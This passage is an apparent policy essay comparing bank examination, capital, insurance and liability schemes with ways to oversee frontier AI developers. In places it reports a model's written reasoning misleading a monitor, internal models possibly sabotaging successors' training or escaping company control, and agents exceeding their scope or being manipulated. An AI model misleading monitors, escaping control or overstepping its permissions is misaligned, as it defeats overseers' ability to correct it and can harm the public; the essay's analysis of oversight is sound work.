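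One failure is limited evidence about examination in general. Outsiders rarely learn about the banks that examiners saved, and decisions that looked reasonable at the time look foolish once a bank has collapsed. Silicon Valley Bank was also not one of the eight banking groups that supervisors watch most closely. The Fed's inspector general found that the bank's examiners lacked expertise when it was a smaller but fast-growing regional bank. A team assigned to an AI company could easily end up lacking expertise too, because the company may be a very different business two years later.

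### Why examiners miss things they could see

The usual explanation is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. In one version, examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. Tarullo accepts that this happens in individual cases but doubts it explains much. A bank has little use for an employee who cannot spot problems, and he cites research suggesting that banks hire more examiners when enforcement gets tougher and they need the expertise.

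He puts more weight on careers inside the agency. Senior officials cannot watch examiners' daily work, so they set priorities, which turn into a checklist. Completing the checklist protects an examiner's career even if the bank later fails for a reason not on it. If she neglects part of it to pursue a suspicion of her own, she may annoy a superior immediately, while the failure she fears is unlikely and perhaps years away. Officials who want tougher supervision tend to lengthen the checklist, which leaves even less time for anything else.

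Checklists would do more harm at an AI developer than at a bank, because the worst danger may be something nobody has thought to list. Tarullo's most hopeful remedy is to have supervisors use AI. A model could review everything the agency holds and flag oddities with no promotion at stake, and officials would have to record what they did about each one. This might also work for supervising AI developers, although the best models for the job would come from the companies under examination.

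Politics also favors leniency. A bank that thinks its examiners are too harsh can complain to their superiors or to a member of Congress, but nobody outside the agency knows when examiners are too soft. In 2006, members of both parties attacked a proposal to make banks more careful about commercial property lending. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them with large losses on such loans. AI developers could make similar complaints and add that a delay would help foreign rivals.

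The US has been scaling back bank examination. The Fed announced in October 2025 that it would cut its supervisory staff by 30%. Since November 2025, a large bank can count as "well managed" even if the Fed rates its governance and controls as deficient. In April 2026 the Fed sharply restricted horizontal examinations. Tarullo thinks it is badly misguided to confine examiners to "material financial risks", though he grants that some examiners had fussed over minor matters of process. The studies that found supervision effective predate these changes, so they describe stronger supervision than banks now face.

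An AI law could copy one safeguard from banking. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate how the bank's supervisor did its job. Most of what the public knows about Silicon Valley Bank's examiners comes from the inspector general's investigation and the Fed's own review. A similar inquiry after every serious AI incident would show whether the supervisor had foreseen the problem.

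### The case for examining AI developers

Peter Wills would allow supervision only as a last resort, and only if the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion and supervision can achieve it. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he concludes that supervising the companies that train the most advanced models meets this test.

Wills's scheme would start with a law barring companies from training a model above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would at first collect regular reports and pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release or require changes. Wills also suggests that they could control the order in which customers receive a new model, so that safety-critical institutions have time to adapt before everyone else gets it.

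The later proposal for dedicated continuous supervision adds permanent teams and a constant flow of information, because companies learn to satisfy predictable tests and much can change between annual inspections. The New York Fed moved in this direction after the 2008 crisis. Before 2011, its risk specialists went from bank to bank on separate projects, and fewer than 5% spent most of their time on one firm. After a reorganization that year, more than 30% did.

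Under the proposal, examiners would read whatever the developer's own safety staff rely on, or should rely on:

- the reasoning that models write out before they act
- logs of what models did, with customers' identities removed
- the results of internal safety tests, with the means to repeat a surprising one
- versions of a model without its trained refusals, which show what it could do if its safeguards failed
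- in some cases, the weights or the training data, for example to look for material that an attacker had planted

Examiners would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. As in banking, they would start with the company's process for managing risk and go deeper when something looked wrong. They should always read the logs as well, because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

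Such close attention is affordable only because so few companies need it. Between three and six American developers are at the frontier. Nuclear power, the other American industry with permanent inspectors, has 54 plants. A team of 21 examiners for each developer, as at a large New York bank, would cost $10.5 million a year if each examiner cost $500,000. That is about 1% of the $1 billion in annual research spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would begin to regulate a developer. Supervisors could recover the cost through fees on the companies, as financial supervisors commonly do. If cheaper training brought dozens of companies to the frontier, governments would have to reserve full teams for the most dangerous ones.

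The best argument for continuous examination is that developers use models they have not released. In mid-July 2026 Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally, and judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Before anyone outside the company knows about such a model, it could introduce flaws into its successor's training or escape the company's control, or a foreign spy could steal it. A regulator that examined models only when developers asked to release them would be too late to prevent any of these.

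### Pay, secrets and discretion

Bank supervisors already have trouble hiring. The FDIC partly blamed unfilled posts and a lack of relevant skills for its poor oversight of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. Most people who can judge a frontier model's safety could earn far more by building one. Wills thinks governments could attract some of them with public service and real authority. Fees from developers might also pay for salaries above normal civil service levels.

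Capture could be worse in AI than in banking, even if Tarullo is right that few bank examiners are seeking jobs at banks. The field is small, and many examiners would have worked at one developer and have friends at another. They might also share the developers' assumptions about which risks are realistic. Supervisors could rotate examiners between developers, as the New York Fed does between banks. It moves team members to another firm within five years, and the officers who led its largest teams stayed for an average of only 2.3 years. Supervisors could also require examiners to wait several years before joining a developer, or have a second agency check the first one's work.

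Rotation creates its own security risk. With about five developers, an examiner who moved every two or three years would soon know the secrets of most of the industry. Spies would have good reason to target her, and the companies would worry about her carrying information from one to the next. Examiners can reduce the risk by inspecting weights on the developer's premises, without making a second copy. They could do less sensitive work elsewhere, as bank supervisors increasingly do now that they can access banks' systems remotely.

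Examiners' discretion is harder to manage. Tarullo wants bank examiners to defend the balance between lending and safety set by published rules, without quietly raising the requirements. AI has few such rules, so examiners of AI developers would have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, much as bank examiners did in the 1960s. They could judge two developers differently for doing the same thing.

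The politicians who oversee the examiners could also use that freedom. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the legal protection that kept presidents from dismissing the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to two of the three federal bank regulators, though probably not to the Fed. An AI supervisor inside an ordinary government department would have even less protection. A president could tell it to go easy on a favored company or to delay the models of a company that had criticized the government. Written standards and a right of appeal would help, though developers can game fixed standards.

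### Judging safety without an agreed measure

Examiners would also have no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Nobody can directly observe a bank's risk of failure either, but bank supervisors can draw on decades of loan losses to choose proxies for it, such as capital ratios. No comparable record exists for catastrophic harm from AI.

An examiner can do much of her work without such a measure. She can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether managers overruled a safety team, and whether a monitor catches planted misbehavior. She can also compare the developer's public statements with the evidence in its files.

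METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already does some of this at Anthropic with the company's consent. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the March version. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. Banks and their examiners have similar exchanges, but the public sees almost none of them.

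METR's October 2026 review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, shows what private evidence can add. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

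The reviewers also saw examples, withheld from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn their verdict, but monitoring will matter more as models become more capable. An examiner could have ordered Anthropic to improve its monitoring, whereas METR could only publish its opinion.

METR has also come close to a horizontal examination. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the same danger, that AI agents working inside the company might start running outside its control. The assessment covered four weeks. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That assurance lets readers rely on a redacted report, and a public supervisor could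 give a similar assurance. But participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

### The European Union's powers

Most existing rules for frontier models require less than examination inside the firm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publication lets outsiders criticize a company's promises but not check whether the company keeps them.

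The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its demands for documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk to the whole Union. It can ask for access through the interface customers use or by deeper technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

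These powers are closer to a special investigation than to a permanent team. The Commission has to give reasons for each request, so it needs some idea of what is wrong before it looks. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The AI Office may therefore have no power over a model that a developer uses only internally, which is a serious gap if internal use most needs examination.

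### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most over who would do the examining.

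| Bill | Sponsors | Who examines the models | Safety requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet standards that the government sets |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

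The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank examination. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap in the European rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. An examiner inside the company would be well placed to check compliance with such a limit, because most of the evidence would be in internal records.

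The draft's greatest weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until the summer of 2028. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican formally supports it.

Staff shortages could slow examination further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, about a different proposal, that a requirement to pass government checks would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An overstretched examiner might approve models without proper scrutiny or delay safe ones, and developers would lobby hard against delays.

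### Government examiners or paid auditors

The alternative to a government examiner is an outside auditor whom the developer pays. Anthropic has proposed this arrangement in its own draft bill. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes such audits, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

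Private audit firms can pay higher salaries than a government agency, and they can start work without waiting for the agency to grow. But the developer is their customer. If it can choose among several auditors, each has a reason to be lenient, and more competition could strengthen that reason. Silicon Valley Bank had government examiners and a paid auditor, KPMG, which approved its accounts two weeks before the bank failed. Financial auditors have a narrower job than examiners, but the episode gives little reason to think that private auditors would have been more alert than the examiners were.

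Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence. An auditor may have the competence, but its incentives are poor if the developer can replace it, and it has little influence unless a regulator acts on its findings. A government examiner has more influence and does not depend on the developer for business, but may lack the competence. A law that asked only for "independent" review might wrongly treat the two as equivalent.

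The Institute for Security and Technology observes that creating a market of private assessors may not make sense when there are about five laboratories to assess. Government assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to require independent audits and to let the government, rather than AI companies, set the safety standards. Their letter does not specify who should carry out the audits.

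A mixed arrangement could avoid the worst conflicts of interest. The regulator would choose the auditor, set its fee, bill the developer and receive the full report, including anything the developer wanted to keep from the public. The EU's power to appoint independent experts already allows part of this. The regulator would still need enough skilled staff of its own to tell a good audit from a bad one.

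American developers may have external safety auditors before Congress decides any of this, because the White House's SI ("super intelligence") Force has told frontier developers to hire them by December 31, 2026. Those auditors could do an examiner's job only if their contracts let them choose which records they see, inspect models in internal use, and report what they find to the government even if the developer objects.

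## Capital requirements and other money set aside for losses

Money set aside in advance can pay for the ordinary harms that AI agents cause, such as faulty payments and outages, but it can do much less about the catastrophes that people most fear from AI developers. Capital determines who pays for the losses that occur despite examiners' efforts to find weaknesses early.

### A bank's losses, dollar by dollar

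A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes. It consists mostly of shareholders' money and past profits, which the bank never has to repay. The bank has lent this money out along with its deposits rather than keeping it as cash. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. *Financial Regulations* (Danielsson, 2026) points out that capital is for unexpected losses, because banks make separate provision for the ones they expect.

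Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, which count a risky asset for more than a safe one. The American weights in the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) include 0% for Treasury bonds, 50% for most home mortgages and 100% for most loans to companies. A bank with $10 of Treasury bonds, $20 of mortgages and $70 of company loans has total assets of $100. Its risk-weighted assets are $80, because the bonds count for nothing, the mortgages for $10 and the company loans for $70.

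Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses best, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a "conservation buffer" of 2.5%. This bank needs $3.60 to meet the minimum and another $2.00 to fill the buffer. (Two wider minimums, of 6% and 8%, also count some preferred shares and long-term debt. The example assumes the bank has enough of both.) Suppose the bank has $6.40 of common equity, or 8% of risk-weighted assets, and raised the other $93.60 from depositors and other investors. Some of its company loans then go bad.

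| Total loss | Common equity | Risk-weighted assets | Ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.40 | $80 | 8.0% | None |
| $1 | $5.40 | $79 | 6.8% | Must keep at least 40% of its earnings |
| $2 | $4.40 | $78 | 5.6% | Must keep at least 80% of its earnings |
| $3 | $3.40 | $77 | 4.4% | Below the minimum, so supervisors step in |

The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* lets a bank keep lending normally while it uses up its buffer. The bank only has to limit dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses, so that profits rebuild its capital. A bank just above the minimum cannot make any of these payments.

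An American bank whose capital falls below the minimum has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring it. The bank cannot pay dividends and can grow only as the plan allows. If its equity falls to 2% of total assets, the FDIC may take it over and sell or liquidate it.

A loss of 3% of its assets was enough to put this bank in trouble. Most large banks have more room for losses. Their average capital ratio was near 14% in 2025, according to Danielsson. Banks also dislike using their buffers. When regulators encouraged them to during the pandemic, they held back, partly because they feared what investors would think.

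### Two jobs

Capital absorbs losses, and it also makes risk expensive. If the bank in the example sells its Treasury bonds and lends the $10 to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise by $10 and it needs another 70 cents of equity. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so the new loans have to earn enough to cover the extra cost. Without risk weights, the bank would need the same capital for either asset and have a reason to choose the riskier one.

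Other tools may either compensate victims or encourage firms to be careful, but not both. A fund of fixed size pays victims but gives a firm no reason to be careful, because the firm's contribution stays the same whatever it does. A tax on dangerous activities encourages care but does not compensate victims unless the government sets aside the proceeds for them.

Capital rules also need firm legal backing. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that a weak capital ratio alone did not justify an order against a bank, so Congress gave regulators clear authority later that year. A supervisor of AI developers would need similar authority from the start.

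### How banks lowered their own risk weights

Early international rules put loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed risk weight. From 2007 the Basel II rules let banks use their own models, once a supervisor had approved the models, to estimate each borrower's chance of default. A lower estimate meant a lower risk weight, so the bank needed less capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested banks' estimates of default risk in Germany, where supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of default within a year, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, this reduced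 the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates for all their model-based loans, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, since they did not charge lower interest on them. The underestimates were also larger at banks that were short of capital. The problem was worst in loans made after the rules changed, and banks did not simply lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers on the day of the change. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. They accept that other explanations are possible, but under all of them the banks are less able to absorb losses.

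The Basel Committee responded with the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. In the committee's example, a bank's models produce 76 and the standard weights produce 140, so the bank must use 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. At a requirement of 7%, it needs capital of 7.1 instead of 5.3. The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* started the floor at 50% in January 2023, with increases to follow. The largest American banks already have to calculate their capital both ways and use the stricter result, according to *Capital Recalibration*, a law firm's overview of the 2026 American proposals.

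Standard weights can be wrong too. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight, and then lost heavily on them. Regulators therefore also set a minimum leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, without the weights.

An AI developer that assessed the danger of its own models would have the same incentive as the German banks. If passing a safety test reduced the capital it needed, it would have a financial reason to train models to pass that test. A floor could limit the benefit, but only if someone could set a standard risk weight for an AI model. Even for loans, Danielsson sees no objective benchmark for the right weight, and banks that modeled the same portfolio have produced materially different estimates.

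### A reserve based on revenue

A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed a version of these rules for developers. Each developer would hold a reserve equal to a share of its token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text and actions its models produce. The share would depend on how capable the model is and how well anyone can verify it:

- 1–3% for specialized systems, if formal methods can verify more than 80% of their output
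- 5–10% for general models that have passed standard evaluations and outside testing
- 20–35% or more for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can verify

The percentages are illustrative and not based on any estimate of losses. The aim is to make safety profitable. A developer that could show its model belonged in a lower tier could set aside less money, and investors would value the developer more highly. Independent alignment researchers would assess the model, because a developer pays its own researchers partly in its shares.

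A reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about AI mainly fear extinction and the loss of livelihoods. The former trader agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but said that policymakers can control money and that it is perhaps their only means of pressure. That is a reasonable argument for using the reserve to change behavior, but it does little to justify the reserve as a way to pay for harm.

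Revenue is also a weak proxy for danger. A model that a developer uses only internally earns no token revenue and would need no reserve, although examiners might be needed most for internal use. A developer that halved its prices could sell the same amount of output with half the reserve. A general-purpose agent would usually be in the top tier whether it investigated payments within tight limits or ran code with an open internet connection, because the tiers depend on the model rather than its permissions.

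Banks must hold capital against operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people, systems or outside events. A bank therefore already holds capital against the loss if its AI agent sends money to the wrong account. The Basel Committee sets the amount with a standard formula, based largely on a bank's income, and does not let banks use their own models. The formula is crude, but the Committee can draw on a long history of such losses, which usually amount to only a small part of a bank's income.

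### What the reserve takes for granted

A reserve like this works if harm can be expressed in money, someone can estimate how likely that harm is, the developer sets aside about the right amount, and holding that money changes what the developer does.

Money set aside for losses can make up for a duplicated payment and partly make up for a leaked customer file, for which courts and insurers can at least agree on a sum. It cannot make up for human extinction. A developer's reserve also depends on legal liability in a way that a bank's capital does not. A bad loan automatically reduces a bank's assets, but harm to outsiders costs a developer nothing unless a court or a statute makes it pay. Without that liability, a developer could hold a large reserve that victims had no way to claim.

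The biggest difference between bank loans and AI agents is how well the probability of loss can be estimated. Bankers can count defaults among thousands of similar borrowers. An agent's ordinary errors can also be counted, but tests reveal little about its rarest and worst failures, so any percentage given for the risk of catastrophe would look more precise than the evidence allows.

If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue had to set aside 20% of it for losses, it would hold $10 billion.

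- If its agents cause $1 billion of harm, the reserve pays in full and $9 billion remains.
- If they cause $100 billion of harm, the reserve pays a tenth. The developer may have other assets, but its shares, chips and models would probably lose much of their value after such a disaster. Victims could go without most of the other $90 billion.
- If they cause an irreversible harm, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, no payment puts it right, and there may be nobody in a position to make or collect one.

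The middle case is reasonable when compared with past disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The pandemic estimate equals 320 years of this developer's revenue.

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Its victims don't receive full compensation, and the firm has too little reason to be careful. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, its owners lose no more if the disaster is ten times larger. A small company that runs an agent may face losses large enough to bankrupt it within a few hours.

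A bank-style capital ratio would do little to ensure that an AI developer could pay victims. Banks fund themselves mostly with debt, so a 7% requirement forces them to find more equity. A developer that raised its money mainly by selling shares could easily meet the same requirement, spend the money on chips, and have nothing left to pay victims. An AI reserve would have to consist of safe assets that the developer could sell quickly, which would make it closer to a deposit than to bank capital.

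Whether a reserve changes behavior depends on how much the developer can save by being careful. If the $10 billion earns 4% in government bonds while investors expect a 12% return from the developer, holding the reserve costs about $800 million a year. Moving the model to a 10% tier through safer engineering would save the developer $400 million a year. That would pay for a lot of safety research, but it is only about three days of revenue, and a developer might pay that much to release a model a month before its rivals.

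If a model is opaque, a reserve can still pay for the losses it causes, but the size of the reserve will be a guess. Generality is a bigger problem, because a risk weight applies to a category of assets that behave in roughly known ways, and a general-purpose model does not fit into such a category. An agent with fixed permissions comes closer to fitting into one.

### Insurance for agents in 2026

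Under compulsory insurance, a firm would have to buy cover before it could deploy an agent. Like capital, insurance pays for losses, and it also discourages risk-taking if the premium rises with risk. It requires less money than capital because insurers pool it. Suppose 1,000 businesses each face a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an agent's mistake. Each would need to set aside $1 million to cover that loss on its own. An insurer covering all of them can expect about ten losses a year, so it can charge each business $10,000 a year plus a margin for the insurer's costs and profit.

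Pooling fails if the losses happen at the same time. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer owes $1 billion at once. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of event, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

A law can only make firms buy insurance that insurers are willing to sell, and in 2026 some insurers were moving to exclude AI risks. Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions,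 but as of July it was unclear how many would use them. The insurer Berkley had introduced a broader exclusion in 2025, which removes cover for almost any use of AI from its policies for directors, professional errors and pension trustees. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes commercial insurers as having gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions.

An older insurance policy may cover AI losses because it neither mentions nor excludes them. This silent cover is a bad basis for a compulsory scheme, since neither the insurer nor the policyholder has priced it and a court may have to decide what it includes.

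Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. But these policies are written for break-ins. An agent told to repair a company's network could exploit a flaw on its own and expose customer data without an attacker or a stolen password. An agent could also make an expensive decision while working as designed, and some insurers may not count that as a cyber loss.

Other insurers have started to sell explicit cover. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). It pays for the business's own losses and for claims by others. Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026) lists what can trigger a payment, including an agent exceeding its authorized scope, acting without a required approval,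 leaking data or being manipulated by an attacker.

Several of those triggers make sense only if the business has set limits on its agent. A company that never wrote down what its agent may do would struggle to prove that the agent exceeded its scope. The policy could therefore encourage the same bounded deployments that make validation possible. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which gives the insurer more freedom over wording and price, but state guaranty funds generally do not protect customers if a non-admitted insurer fails.

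Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, combines supervision with insurance. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that it raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that sees every action could collect the loss data everyone lacks. It would also have a reason to block too much, because it would pay for harmful actions it allowed but not for useful ones it blocked.

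Some of the new AI insurance is much narrower. McGee reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (*CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). That cover would not help a customer whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

### Harms with a usable price

Insurers can price a harm if it happens often, causes a measurable loss and does not affect every customer at once. Some harms that AI agents cause meet these conditions.

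| Harm | Evidence on losses | Could it support a price? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty transactions | Firms' own records of errors, refunds and recovered payments | Yes, especially with a spending limit |
| Outages | Cyber insurers' claims for interrupted business | Yes for one firm, not for a model that fails everywhere |
| Fraud against an agent | Banks' records of fraud by people | Partly, because one trick may work on every copy |
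| Wrongly closed laundering alerts | Very little, since most missed laundering stays hidden | No |
| Catastrophe caused by a frontier model | None | No |

Losses from faulty transactions are the easiest to estimate. If an agent makes 100,000 payments a month, gets one in 2,000 wrong and loses an average of $200 on each error, the expected loss is $10,000 a month. An insurer could check that estimate against a few months of records. It would have to redo at least part of this work whenever the vendor changed the model, so it might offer short contracts or require notice of updates.

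Insurers can use past cyber claims to estimate how much an outage caused by an agent would cost, because business interruption is commonly the largest part of those claims. An hour without a payment system costs about the same whether a hacker or an agent caused the outage. It is less certain how often agents will cause outages. Claims Journal reports that insurers have relatively little claims data on losses driven by AI, which makes those losses hard to price.

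Fraud data will become outdated fastest, because criminals keep changing their methods. Records of frauds against bank staff show how much a successful fraud costs, but they are little help in estimating how often an agent will be deceived.

It would be reasonable to require companies that use agents to move other people's money to carry insurance against these everyday harms. This would help most at small companies, which are most likely to be unable to pay. Banks need it less because they already hold capital and have supervisors.

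Compulsory insurance can cover a catastrophe only up to the amount that insurers are willing to sell. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States dealt with this problem for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the damage from an accident can exceed it. A similar cap for AI would make developers insurable by leaving the public to bear the largest losses.

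### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors to cover losses that insurers will not risk covering. Insurers already raise money this way for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors buy a bond, and a separate company holds their money in safe assets. Whoever wants the protection pays the investors a high annual return. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes to cover the losses, and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is already set aside, victims could still receive it if the developer went bankrupt.

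Each developer's annual payment would depend partly on a safety index compiled from independent assessments, so safer companies would pay less. The essay assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain. A developer would then pay 10% to 14% of the sum insured each year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide between $350 million and $500 million of cover.

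That is at most 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster. The essay suggests that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 5%. At a price of 10% to 14%, a developer also pays five to seven times the expected loss, so a rich company would keep the risk itself unless the law forbade it.

The 2% is assumed rather than measured, and the safety index would have the same problem. It would rely on evaluators such as METR, who doubt that current methods would reveal a serious risk. Companies default often enough to show which credit ratings were wrong, but a safety index might go years without such a check, while developers learned what raised their scores.

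A bond's designers would also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. They could wait for a court to award damages, which is accurate but slow. They could choose a measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources, which is quick but may not match the harm done. Or they could pay out when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set total, which avoids arguments over whose model was responsible but weakens each company's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which a technical failure would freeze the money until a court had confirmed liability.

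Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, whereas an AI disaster would probably push down AI shares at the same time as bondholders lost their money. The essay proposes that investors hedge by betting against technology shares. It adds that a failure to sell the bonds would be a warning about the risk. That might be true, but investors could also refuse to buy them because they didn't know how to calculate the risk.

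### Making developers answer for each other

Friedman's proposal is modeled on insurance guaranty associations, through which a state's insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would owe more, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue.

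The main attraction is that developers would have a reason to watch each other, since each would lose money if a reckless rival caused a disaster. They also know more about the technology than officials do. They might agree on common safety practices and outside audits, or share model-control tools that none of them could profitably sell. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

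Sharing the cost could also make a developer less careful, since its rivals would pay part of it. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make rivals pay only once the responsible company has exhausted its own funds, as guaranty associations do. But he worries that the bankrupt company might be close to an important safety discovery, or that a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its staff and models. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, with the payments treated as loans that the responsible company must repay.

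Guaranty associations work because one failed insurer is usually small compared with all the others combined. Only about five companies develop frontier AI. If each had a $10 billion reserve and one caused $100 billion of harm, the five reserves combined would cover half. To cover all of it, each of the other four would have to contribute $22.5 billion, more than twice its reserve, while investors were pulling out of the whole industry. A rule meant to make one company's failure less costly could therefore bankrupt several others, and a macroprudential supervisor would have to limit what each could owe.

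The formula would have weaknesses too, because computing power has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Companies would find it hard to monitor rivals whose most dangerous models are secret and internal, unless the law gave them or a shared auditor access. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme has no effect unless courts hold developers liable.

In this example, shared liability is still the best of the three for a harm between about $10 billion and $50 billion, because it adds real money and nobody has to estimate the probability in advance. Insurance suits smaller, more frequent harms. If a harm is irreversible, the threat of having to pay can at most make developers more careful beforehand. This is one reason Mehta would build his buffers from testing and restrictions instead of money.

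## Buffers made of testing and restrictions instead of money

A buffer made of testing and restrictions can make a dangerous AI system more expensive to run, just as capital requirements make a risky loan more expensive for a bank. It can also make an accident less likely, but it provides no money to cover the damage if one happens. Mehta's design is the most detailed version of the idea. It would require a developer whose system scores as riskier to test it more, isolate it more and expand its use more slowly. The design is untried, and its thresholds are illustrative.

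The buffers are half of a larger scheme. In the other half, developers' staff and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a specialist group that has a plan ready, and watch for the same problem appearing at several developers.

### Compute, autonomy and reach

Mehta's main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR. It estimates how much damage a system could do if it pursued the wrong aims:

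ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. "Effective" usually means that the figure includes the effect of better training methods as well as more hardware. A is autonomy, which runs from 0 for a system that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most agentic system observed in the industry. R is reach, the share of other systems and users the model could affect, measured against the most widely deployed model.

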